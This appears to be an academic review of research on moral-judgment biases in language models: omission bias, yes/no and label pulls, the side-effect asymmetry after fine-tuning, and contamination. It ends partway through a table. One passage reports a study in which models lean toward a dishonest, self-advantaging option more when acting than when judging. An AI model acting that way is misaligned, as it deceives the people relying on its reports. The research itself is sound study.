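Answering "no" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version but lets it die quickly in the second. A model that consistently favors one outcome for the deer should therefore answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. The final column shows the rate of omission bias minus the rate of action bias, which is the model's net lean towards "no".

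| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 | 0.427 |
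| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 | −0.164 |

The number after each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters. In all three families, the larger model answered "no" to both questions less often than the smaller one. Three pairs are too few to show that this holds generally, and the larger models may also differ in their training.

The rate of double "no" answers also reflects both a lean toward "no" and inconsistency. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would say "no" to both a quarter of the time, but it would say "yes" to both equally often, so its net lean would be zero. Qwen's larger model had a double "no" rate 0.109 lower than the smaller model's, but its net lean was only 0.039 smaller, so most of its improvement came from being more consistent. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias in the table, but it leaned strongly toward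 "yes".

None of these figures separates omission bias from a tendency to answer "no". Inaction is "no" in both versions of every scenario, so the benchmark includes only the equivalent of the two "leave" questions. Lee and colleagues did guard against a related problem by never making the friend in such scenarios a boss or a commander, because a model might then say "no" out of deference. But they did not vary the answer word, and they need that control to support their suggestion that the bias is more than a surface effect of wording. They could easily add it by asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?", to which a model that prefers inaction should say "yes".

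The benchmark also has no human participants, so it cannot show whether these rates are higher than people's.

### How the choice of scenarios raises the rate

Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which moral theories disagree. They started with 657 usable pairs and had GPT-4.1-mini answer each one five times, each time following a different school of moral philosophy. One school, for example, judges acts by their effect on total well-being, and another by whether everyone could follow the same rule. They kept a scenario only if at least one school consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite.

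This selection greatly increased how often models answered "no" to both questions. The eight models did so in about 30% of the selected scenarios on average, compared with 12% of a random sample of the rejected ones and 17% of a random sample of the full set. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had lower rates but showed the same pattern, with 16.6% for selected scenarios and 5.7% for rejected ones. The 30% rate therefore applies to hard, contested choices and would overstate how often the same models favour inaction in ordinary ones.

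Lee and colleagues treat the increase as a sign that their method finds scenarios which bring out omission bias. People, too, may be more reluctant to act when they are unsure what is right. But a habit of answering "no" should also affect answers most when a model has no clear view of the case, so the increase fits either explanation.

They also tried four changes to the prompt. Averaged across the eight models, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut the rate of double "no" answers from 0.300 to 0.140 and raised the rate of double "yes" answers from 0.062 to 0.143, so the net lean toward "no" disappeared. Asking for a general moral principle before the answer reduced double "no" answers to 0.207. The other two prompts asked for a tentative answer first. Double "no" answers rose to 0.404 when the model then had to argue against its answer, and to 0.567 when it had to imagine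 the situation with the default reversed.

The two prompts that strengthened the effect both had the model answer "yes" or "no" first. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model in doubt first expresses a preference for inaction and then rationalises it. Alternatively, an initial "no" may make another "no" more likely. The results don't show which explanation is right, and neither fits Llama-3.1-8B very well, because asking it for a moral principle first raised double "no" answers from 0.491 to 0.896.

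### Separating stance from pull

Huang (2026) set out to measure the answering habit itself in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. He used 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues, and collected 1.35 million answers from ten models. Each model ran with one or more reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

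Each dilemma sets a cost-benefit course, which breaks a moral rule for the greater good, against a course that keeps the rule. The basic test is a pair of questions that differ in a single word: "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" of the cost-benefit course. Saying "yes" to the first endorses that course, and so does saying "no" to the second. Let p₊ be the share of answers that endorse it when "yes" is the endorsing word, and p₋ the share when "no" is. Huang then calculates two numbers:

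z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first, z, is the model's stance, from −1 (always favors the rule) to +1 (always favors the cost-benefit option). The second, b, is the model's bias toward answering "no" or "yes", from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

Suppose a model endorses the cost-benefit course 20% of the time when asked whether it approves, and 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes. Then z = 0.20 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.10 and b = 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. The model only slightly favours the cost-benefit course, but it strongly tends to answer "no". A researcher who asked only whether it approves would find 80% of answers against the course and conclude that the model puts rules first, while one who asked only whether it opposes would find 90% in favour and conclude the opposite.

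The same arithmetic applies to the deer case. If p₊ is how often a model chooses euthanasia when that takes a "yes", and p₋ is how often it does so when that takes a "no", then b equals the net lean in the benchmark table with its sign reversed. So the quantity Lee and colleagues interpret as a moral bias has the same form as the one Huang interprets as an artefact of the answer format.

Between the two deer questions, the default changes along with the meaning of "no", so b includes both a preference for inaction and a pull towards the word. In the approve-or-oppose pair, the story and the default stay fixed, so a preference for inaction shifts p₊ and p₋ in the same direction and ends up in z, while b measures the answering habit. A researcher who ran both tests on the same scenarios could subtract the second b from the first to estimate the preference for inaction, provided that the pull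 towards "no" is equally strong in each test.

That may not be a safe assumption. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both studies. On the deer benchmark, its net lean was 0.174, meaning it answered "no" about 59% of the time. On the approve-or-oppose questions without extended reasoning, its b was −0.91, meaning it answered "no" about 95% of the time. The stories, instructions and questions all differed, but a pull toward "no" that varies this much is hardly a fixed property of the model that researchers could measure once and subtract.

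### Word, position and verdict

In a normal yes-or-no question, "yes" is a particular word, usually comes first in the instruction "answer yes or no", and expresses an affirmative verdict. A model could be responding to any of these three features.

Huang separates position from the rest by also printing the options as "no or yes". A pull towards the first or last option then changes direction, while a pull towards a word does not. If b₁ is the pull with "yes" printed first and b₂ the pull with "no" printed first, then:

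word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

To separate a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from a preference for the verdict it expresses, he replaces both words with neutral labels. In one version, the model might answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and other versions swap the letters and their order. If a model keeps picking whichever letter means "yes", both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes, it must be favoring the affirmative verdict.

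The table compares Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from OpenAI, both without extended reasoning. The first three figures come from the yes-or-no questions and the last from the versions with letters.

| Component | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull with "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | about −0.05 |
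| Pull towards the affirmative verdict | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had a strong pull towards the word "no" and a weaker one towards whichever option came last. The two pulls added up to −0.91 when "no" came last, and partly cancelled to leave −0.49 when "yes" came last. Once letters had replaced the words, the model showed no general tendency to reject what a question proposed, as its verdict pull was indistinguishable from zero.

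GPT-5.6-Luna would pass the usual check, which is to reverse the question and look for a change. But it strongly favoured the affirmative verdict with neutral labels, and again when Huang used numbers or plus and minus signs. In the ordinary questions, "yes" also gives the affirmative verdict, so a bias against the word may have cancelled a bias towards the verdict. That would explain why the usual check did not reveal the bias towards the verdict.

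Huang substantially qualifies the finding about Luna in his supplement. Luna's verdict pull was +0.42 when he reversed questions by swapping "approve" for "oppose". When he instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the pull fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and none of the lower figures differed reliably from zero. The pull may therefore be specific to questions about approving and opposing. A person can see reasons both to approve and to oppose a painful choice, and a model's "yes" to both might reflect the same ambivalence.

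This raises a broader objection, because a neutral person can also sensibly say that they neither approve nor oppose something. "No" to both would then be a coherent answer and not a bias. Huang offers three replies:

- When models stated their decision in their own words, they committed to one course 97.5% of the time, so they were rarely neutral.
- The pull towards "no" collapsed when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", although neutrality should not depend on labels.
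- Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both near neutral on almost all of the dilemmas, but their word pulls were −0.70 and −0.03.

The second reply is the most convincing because it keeps the approve-or-oppose questions and changes only the code for answering them. Together, the replies make it unlikely that neutrality explains Sonnet 4.5's answers.

Extended reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's total pull moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's verdict pull fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at its highest reasoning setting. In Sonnet 4.6, the most extensive reasoning almost removed the position effect but left the word effect in place. Newer models did not reliably show weaker pulls than older ones, and all 23 configurations had at least one measurable pull.

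### When the labels reverse the moral preference

Labels can affect answers even without the words "yes" and "no". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. The earlier experiment used 50,000 such choices to estimate each model's preferences on nine dimensions, such as sparing the young over the old, more people over fewer, and staying on course over swerving.

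Oh and Demberg first reproduced the published results for LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, including a preference for action. They then relabelled the same cases "(A)" and "(B)". The model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its estimated preferences reversed. When they kept the original labels but swapped them between the cases, the model strongly favoured "Case 1" whatever it contained.

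A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the scenarios are unbalanced. Suppose young people survive in 60% of the outcomes labelled "(B)". A model that always picks "(B)" will spare the young 60% of the time without considering age. Oh and Demberg found that the original scenarios distributed features unevenly across the two labels. When they generated a balanced set, some models showed no significant preference on several dimensions and seemed to choose at random.

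The result is worth taking seriously because Huang found the same kind of label and position effects in much newer models. On its own, a result from a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters is weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026.

### Why hard cases are the most affected

Oh and Demberg also found that models chose accurately and steadily, whatever the wording, when the scenario was not a dilemma. Huang explains this kind of pattern with a simple equation. If θ is how strongly a model favours one course, m is the pull of the answer format and s is how gradually its answers change as θ changes, then:

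p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With m = −0.2 and s = 0.2, a model that is evenly split (θ = 0) has p₊ = 0.27 and p₋ = 0.73, so the answer word moves the result by 46 percentage points. If the model clearly favours the course (θ = 0.8), the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, and the word moves the result by only 4 points. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the result less when the model has a firm view.

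A model can therefore look unbiased only because it has firm views on most of the dilemmas in the test. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning showed almost no word pull even though it was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, which suggests that it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unbiased, but it was near a tie on only three. According to the fitted equation, it had a strong pull towards "no" that its firm views mostly concealed.

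The same reasoning applies to the deer benchmark, which selected scenarios on which five schools of philosophy disagreed. If those scenarios also left the models close to a tie, an unchanged pull towards "no" would produce more double "no" answers in the selected set than in the rejected one. This may explain at least part of the rise from 0.12 to 0.30.

### Is there a judgement underneath?

Oh and Demberg concluded that the model they examined most closely had no consistent moral preferences in these dilemmas. Huang reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models because he also measured their views without yes-or-no questions.

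In one method, models rated how acceptable, right or advisable each of the two courses of action was, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The high end meant acceptable in some versions and unacceptable in others. Huang converted the ratings to a common scale and subtracted the average for the rule-keeping course from the average for the cost-benefit course. The result, θ, can range from −1 to +1. Each question had its own conversation, so a model could not look back at its earlier answers and match them. Estimates of θ still varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions, while the pulls in the yes-or-no questions reached 0.91.

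In the other method, models stated in their own words what they would do, and a second model recorded the course of action chosen in each reply. Two such classifiers from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned a reply to opposite courses. For each configuration, Huang correlated these decisions with the ratings across the dilemmas, and the median correlation was r = 0.87. The stance z from balanced yes-or-no questions matched the free-text decisions equally well.

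Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" so often that its yes-or-no answers barely distinguished one dilemma from another. Its ratings, however, ranked the dilemmas much as the other models' did, so they revealed a stable ordering of the cases that the usual yes-or-no question could not.

This is good evidence that these models have consistent stances on the dilemmas, but not yet that those stances include an omission bias. As in the comparisons between models and people, a high correlation can hide a consistent shift towards inaction. θ doesn't isolate a preference for inaction either, because it measures support for the cost-benefit course, which requires action in some dilemmas and inaction in others.

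The second study by Cheung and colleagues is still the best evidence that models prefer inaction and not just the word "no". The models favoured inaction even though the researchers varied what the answer words meant. Huang's ratings could provide a stricter test, because several of his stories, including ones about medicine, a ransom and assisted suicide, have both an action and an omission version. If a model rates a course as more acceptable when it requires no action, the answer words cannot explain the difference. The free-text decisions would provide a second check, and people could answer the same questions for comparison.

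## Does pretraining or fine-tuning produce the effects?

Developers use nearly all of a model's human-written training text in pretraining, which produces the base model. If models learn moral effects from that text, base models should show them too. An effect that appears only after fine-tuning must come at least partly from the example conversations and human ratings of answers used in fine-tuning.

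Cheung and colleagues compared pretrained and fine-tuned models in their fourth study to find the source of the omission and yes-no biases. According to Dolan, they tested three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases, so the researchers suspect that fine-tuning causes them.

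Centaur makes the study more informative than a before-and-after comparison. The base model might show no bias because it can't handle the questions, but that explanation is less plausible for Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's answers in experiments and also shows no bias. So fine-tuning doesn't automatically create these biases, and the material developers use for it seems to matter. However, the evidence comes from one family of models, and Centaur's result is slightly odd, because people show some omission bias and a model trained on their answers should too.

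### The side-effect asymmetry before and after fine-tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli compared base and fine-tuned models on the side-effect asymmetry. They used 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, even though he knows it will kill babies, and he does not care. The model answers "Did Bill intentionally cause the death of babies?" with a number from 0 to 10.

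The team collected 283 ratings of each story from each model, at temperatures between 0.85 and 1.15. They measured the asymmetry as the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average rating for helpful ones.

| Model | Base: harm | Base: help | Base: gap | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Fine-tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
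| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap between intentionality ratings for harmful and helpful side effects in all six models. In five of them, it also raised the ratings for helpful side effects, so part of the change was a general tendency to rate side effects as more intentional. The largest Gemma model was the only one whose two ratings moved in opposite directions.

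Raimondi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people gave average ratings of 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models had about half the human gap, while Gemma-2-27B had almost twice the human gap. So the results don't show that fine-tuned models generally exaggerate the human effect. The human figure is also rough because it comes from only 22 people, who answered 20 of the 80 stories.

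Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's 283 ratings don't represent independent agents, but their statistical tests treat each run as if it were a participant. Running a model ten times as often would cut the standard error of its average by about two-thirds and could make even a tiny gap statistically significant, without adding evidence about other stories or models. The tests show that the averages differ for these models, stories and prompt. The gap grew in all three model families, which is better evidence that fine-tuning matters.

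### Can a base model use the scale?

A fine-tuned model has been trained extensively to answer questions in the requested format, while a base model has only been trained to continue documents. The base model's near-zero gap might therefore mean that it has no asymmetry, or that it can't express one as a number from 0 to 10.

Developmental psychologists know this problem from testing children. A child may fail a test of reasoning because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. They call such difficulties auxiliary task demands, meaning challenges in a test that have nothing to do with the ability under study. (Despite the similar name, these are not demand effects.)

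*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) looked for the same problem in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to predict the last word of a passage. Hu and Frank measured the probability that each model gave to the correct word, first as a continuation of the passage and then as the answer to a question asking which word was most likely to come next. The models generally did worse when asked the question.

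The difference was larger for smaller models, and for one model it was larger earlier in training. Hu and Frank found a similar relationship with size when models judged grammar or solved analogies, but the relationship was not reliable in a fourth task, which used problems with a tempting wrong answer.

They didn't test moral judgements or fine-tuned models, but the rating task has the same weakness. A base model has to treat the text as a request, produce a judgement about Bill and convert it into a number. Raimondi and colleagues' printed prompt doesn't explain what 0 and 10 mean, so the model must also infer that 10 means "yes".

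A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share q of a model's ratings depend on the story and the rest are noise that is the same for harm and help. Then:

observed gap = q × underlying gap

The observed gap is 0.24 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.60 for its fine-tuned version. The base version could have the same underlying gap as the fine-tuned one and produce the observed 0.24 if only 15% of its ratings depended on the story. The share would be 13% for Gemma-2-9B and 4% for Mistral.

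The spread of the ratings is consistent with the base models guessing. If a model picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random, its average over 40 stories would have a standard deviation of about 0.50 between runs. For the base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the standard deviation was between 0.59 and 0.62. However, fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B's average for helpful side effects had a standard deviation of 0.61, and the model still showed a large gap, so the spread alone doesn't prove that the base models were guessing.

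Model size offers weak evidence against the explanation that the rating task hides an asymmetry in base models. Larger models should be better at expressing such an asymmetry, but Gemma's base gap was 0.51 with 9 billion parameters and 0.39 with 27 billion. The task may well still hide an effect, but nobody can tell from these results how large it is.

### What happened with other biases

Similar evidence already existed for non-moral biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested the certainty effect, among others. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but tend to prefer the $4,000 gamble when both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. The researchers scored each model from −1 to 1 by how much more often it chose the $3,000 when that sum was certain than when it was not.

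The base version of Mistral scored 0.03 and its fine-tuned version scored 0.29. GPT-3 scored 0.00, a later version with instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) scored 0.24, and one that also had training on human feedback scored 0.67. The GPT comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two kinds of training, because OpenAI has not published everything else that changed between the versions.

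Itzhak and colleagues tried to limit the effect of task demands on the base models. They compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of relying on the models to write one, and corrected for any general preference for one of the answers. They also tried placing a few unrelated questions and answers, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, before the real question to show the models the format.

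With these examples, the base Mistral model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the fine-tuned version's original 0.29. The fine-tuned version's score also rose with examples, so the two still differed. The other base models' scores stayed low. An apparent lack of bias can therefore come from the format in one model and persist across formats in another, so researchers have to check each model separately.

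*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reached a different conclusion about where biases come from. The researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Flan and Tulu-2, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. If the instruction data created the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar bias patterns, whereas if pretraining did, the similarity should be between models with the same base.

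The models grouped more closely by base model (0.104) than by instruction data (0.028), on a measure of grouping that runs from −1 to 1. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped heavily, but fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same ordering.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because pretraining may give a model tendencies that barely show until fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions. But fine-tuning didn't always strengthen biases in the human direction. T5's certainty score rose from 0.09 to 0.17, while OLMo's went from 0.00 to −0.13, the opposite of the human effect. The experiments show that an effect can first appear during fine-tuning and still depend on pretraining, but they don't establish where the side-effect asymmetry comes from, since they covered other biases.

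### A fairer test

A better test of the side-effect asymmetry would let the base model do what its developers trained it to do. A researcher could write the story as ordinary text, end with a phrase such as "Bill caused this", and compare the probabilities of "intentionally" and "unintentionally" as the next words. For each story, the score would be:

s = log P(intentionally | story) − log P(unintentionally | story)

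The asymmetry is then s(harm) − s(help), which removes any general preference for either answer. Suppose a model gives "intentionally" a probability of 0.40 and "unintentionally" 0.20 after the harmful version, then 0.25 and 0.35 after the helpful one. The scores are 0.69 and −0.34, so the asymmetry is 1.03. The model would show the effect even if its written answers were incoherent.

Reading probabilities also removes the need for hundreds of repeated answers. For a rating scale, a researcher can calculate the average rating by weighting each number from 0 to 10 by its probability. The unit of analysis is then the story, as it should be when the question is whether the effect holds for new stories.

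The test would need at least two checks. First, the model should give the answer words a substantial share of the probability, because a preference between two very unlikely words may mean little. Second, the researcher should include stories in which someone clearly wants the outcome and stories in which the outcome is clearly an accident. If the base model can't tell these two kinds of story apart, a zero result on the side-effect stories is uninformative.

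The same format can also affect the two models differently. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports an example from a study of whether models act on their own moral judgements. In one story, Dana's hospital will get a bonus, and she will probably keep her job, if she reports shorter waiting times than the real ones. The model either judges what Dana should do or plays Dana and chooses. The study measures how much more probability the model gives to the dishonest option when it acts than when it judges.

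On 310 such scenarios, a fine-tuned version of OLMo-3 scored −0.019 in plain text and +0.033 in the chat format it was trained on, even though the scenarios offered no incentive to break the rules. So whether it seemed more or less cautious when acting than when judging depended on the format. A researcher who used plain text for both a base model and this one might have attributed a difference that came from the format to fine-tuning.

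A fair comparison would therefore run each model in both formats, and perhaps show it a few neutral examples first, as Itzhak and colleagues did. If the base model passes the checks but still shows no asymmetry, the case that fine-tuning creates the effect becomes much stronger.

### Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the asymmetry arises. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which reads and updates a long list of numbers for every token, known as the residual stream. The team used activation patching to move this state from the base model into the fine-tuned one:

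1. They ran the base model on a story and saved its residual stream at one layer, l.
2. They ran the fine-tuned model on the same story and replaced its residual stream at layer l with the saved one.
3. They let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the calculation and recorded the rating.
4. They repeated this for all 80 stories, calculated the gap between harm and help, and then moved on to the next layer.

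Patching at the best layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning puts the bias in particular middle and later layers, and that patching can remove it without further training.

The first part of that conclusion is too strong. The residual stream at layer l contains everything that the earlier layers have passed on, so the patch effectively joins the first l layers of the base model to the remaining layers of the fine-tuned one, rather than replacing a moral component. If the fine-tuned model's early layers help it recognise a question or use a scale, the patch removes that help as well. The experiment shows that the later layers can't produce the asymmetry from the base model's state, but not that any layer contains a separate moral bias.

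The gap also fell further than it should have if the patch had only restored the base model's judgements. The unpatched base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had gaps of 0.24 and 0.51, while the patched models had gaps of 0.00 and 0.03. This suggests that combining the models may have disrupted their answers. Part of the drop could also be luck, because the reported gap is the lowest among dozens of layers.

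They did check whether patching damaged the models' general abilities and found only small average losses on four standard tests. Individual scores changed much more in Mistral, as the next table shows. MMLU consists of exam questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model and test | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.593 |
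| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 0.426 | 0.559 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.644 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.541 | 0.534 |

Patching moved Mistral's MMLU score almost all the way back to the base model's, and its TruthfulQA score about three-quarters of the way. Llama's MMLU score also moved most of the way back, but its TruthfulQA score hardly changed. The patch kept the models working but undid much more of their fine-tuning than just the side-effect asymmetry.

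A more specific experiment would use only the fine-tuned model and copy activations, a small piece at a time, between the harmful and helpful versions of one story. It would also have the model rate plainly deliberate and plainly accidental acts. If a patch removed the side-effect asymmetry but the model still rated deliberate and accidental acts differently, the result could not be explained by the model losing its ability to use the scale. Researchers could also reverse the original procedure by passing the fine-tuned model's early state to the base model's later layers, to see whether the asymmetry appears.

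### Example answers or human preferences?

Fine-tuning usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers. In preference training, they make it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that people, or a model used in their place, choose over others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for this. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers according to a score.

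Raimondi and colleagues leave open whether pretraining or fine-tuning produces the side-effect asymmetry. Work from 2025 and 2026 has separated the effects of the two stages on other behaviours, and the stage responsible varies by behaviour.

Reblitz-Richardson tested OLMo-3 after each training stage on 586 scenarios like Dana's, measuring how much an incentive to do wrong widened the difference between the model's actions and its judgments. This effect was already 0.015 after supervised fine-tuning. DPO didn't increase it, and reinforcement learning added only about 0.004. But DPO made the model lean further towards the advantageous option when it acted, even with nothing at stake.

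Stances on public issues follow a similar pattern. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that the positions a model acquired in supervised fine-tuning on topics such as abortion stayed largely the same through three kinds of preference training. The experiments used two popular datasets, so other preference data might have a larger influence.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) found the reverse for advice that loses sight of the user's goal. One form of this failure had a rate of 52.3% in the OLMo-2 base model both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but 13.8% after DPO. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) also found that later training had a strong influence. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness weakened compassionate values from earlier training more than supervised fine-tuning did, even though it used less than a third as much data.

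Whether fine-tuning produces the effect depends on the training recipe, even when the base model is the same. Reblitz-Richardson compared two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama 3.1 base model, one from Meta and one from the research institute Ai2. In Meta's version, the incentive widened the difference between acting and judging by 0.028. In Ai2's version, Tulu 3, the figure was 0.001, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect was already missing after supervised fine-tuning.

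### What the origin says about absorbed text

The possible results of a fair test would support different versions of the claim that models absorb moral effects from text.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The base model already shows the full effect | Learning to predict human writing is enough, whether the model picked up patterns of wording or learned to track characters' intentions. |
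| The base model shows a weak effect that fine-tuning strengthens | Text supplied the tendency, and fine-tuning made the model express it more consistently. |
| The effect first appears after supervised fine-tuning | General text isn't enough to produce it. The example answers, which are also text, may contain the asymmetry or teach a way of answering that creates it. |
| The effect first appears after preference training | People's choices between answers matter most. The model may have learned that they prefer replies which condemn harm. |
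| The effect depends on the recipe, with the base model held fixed | The developers' choices determine whether it appears, so it isn't a general consequence of training on human text. |

Raimondi and colleagues suggest that predicting text gives models a latent asymmetry, which fine-tuning amplifies by rewarding consistent evaluations. The small positive gaps they found in the larger base models fit this account, but the gaps could also be small because those models have a strong asymmetry and use the rating scale poorly.

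The first two results would also not settle whether the effects involve moral processing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that OLMo-3's internal representation of moral content forms during pretraining and survives fine-tuning, so an effect learned from text could still involve some form of moral processing. An effect that first appears in preference training could also be more than an attempt to please, because that training could make a model use information it already had.

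Researchers could now test whether the side-effect asymmetry comes from pretraining or fine-tuning without training a new model. OLMo-3's developers have released its base model and the versions from later stages of training, so researchers could apply the same stories, probability measurements and checks to each version to see when the effect appears. A rise in the effect from one stage to another would be convincing only if the model's ability to distinguish deliberate acts from accidents didn't rise by a similar amount.

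## Could models be repeating published results?

If a base model showed the side-effect asymmetry, it could have learned it from the many stories people write about harm and blame. It could also have learned it through contamination, from the papers, textbooks and blog posts that reprint Knobe's story and report how people answered. A contaminated model may be able to give the human answer without judging the story.

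The model might recall a single item, such as the chairman story, along with the answer that usually follows it, but that would not help with a new story. It might instead recall Knobe's finding and apply it, but only to stories that resemble his published experiment. Or it might have learned from thousands of unrelated texts how people generally talk about someone who knowingly causes harm. Only this general pattern should carry over to stories that nobody would connect with a study.

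Models have learned a good deal about psychologists' materials. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could reproduce the questions and scoring rules, and could adjust their answers to reach a score the researchers requested.

A model may also store material without using it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test questions to training data. Seeing the questions raised scores more for larger models and for models that had seen them more often, but long training on other text could weaken or even reverse the effect. A large model is therefore more likely to repeat a stored answer to the widely reprinted chairman story than to an obscure vignette.

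### Small edits that change the meaning

Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's across 464 scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that this agreement depended on familiar wording. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded items, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70b and Centaur rated both sets ten times each.

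| Original act | Changed to | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the lift before an elderly neighbour gets in | an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
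| Finding a briefcase and trying to locate its owner | its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection | into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |
| Helping to start a colleague's car and missing the start of a concert | of one's own wedding | 2.90 → 1.20 | 2.96 → 3.84 |

People's average rating moved from approval to disapproval, or the reverse, on eight of the 30 items, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. But its ratings did change, and they changed most when rats replaced cats, which was also the edit that changed people's ratings most.

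The next table compares all four models. The average change ignores direction, so it also counts changes that went the opposite way from people's.

| | Average change after rewording | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
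| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
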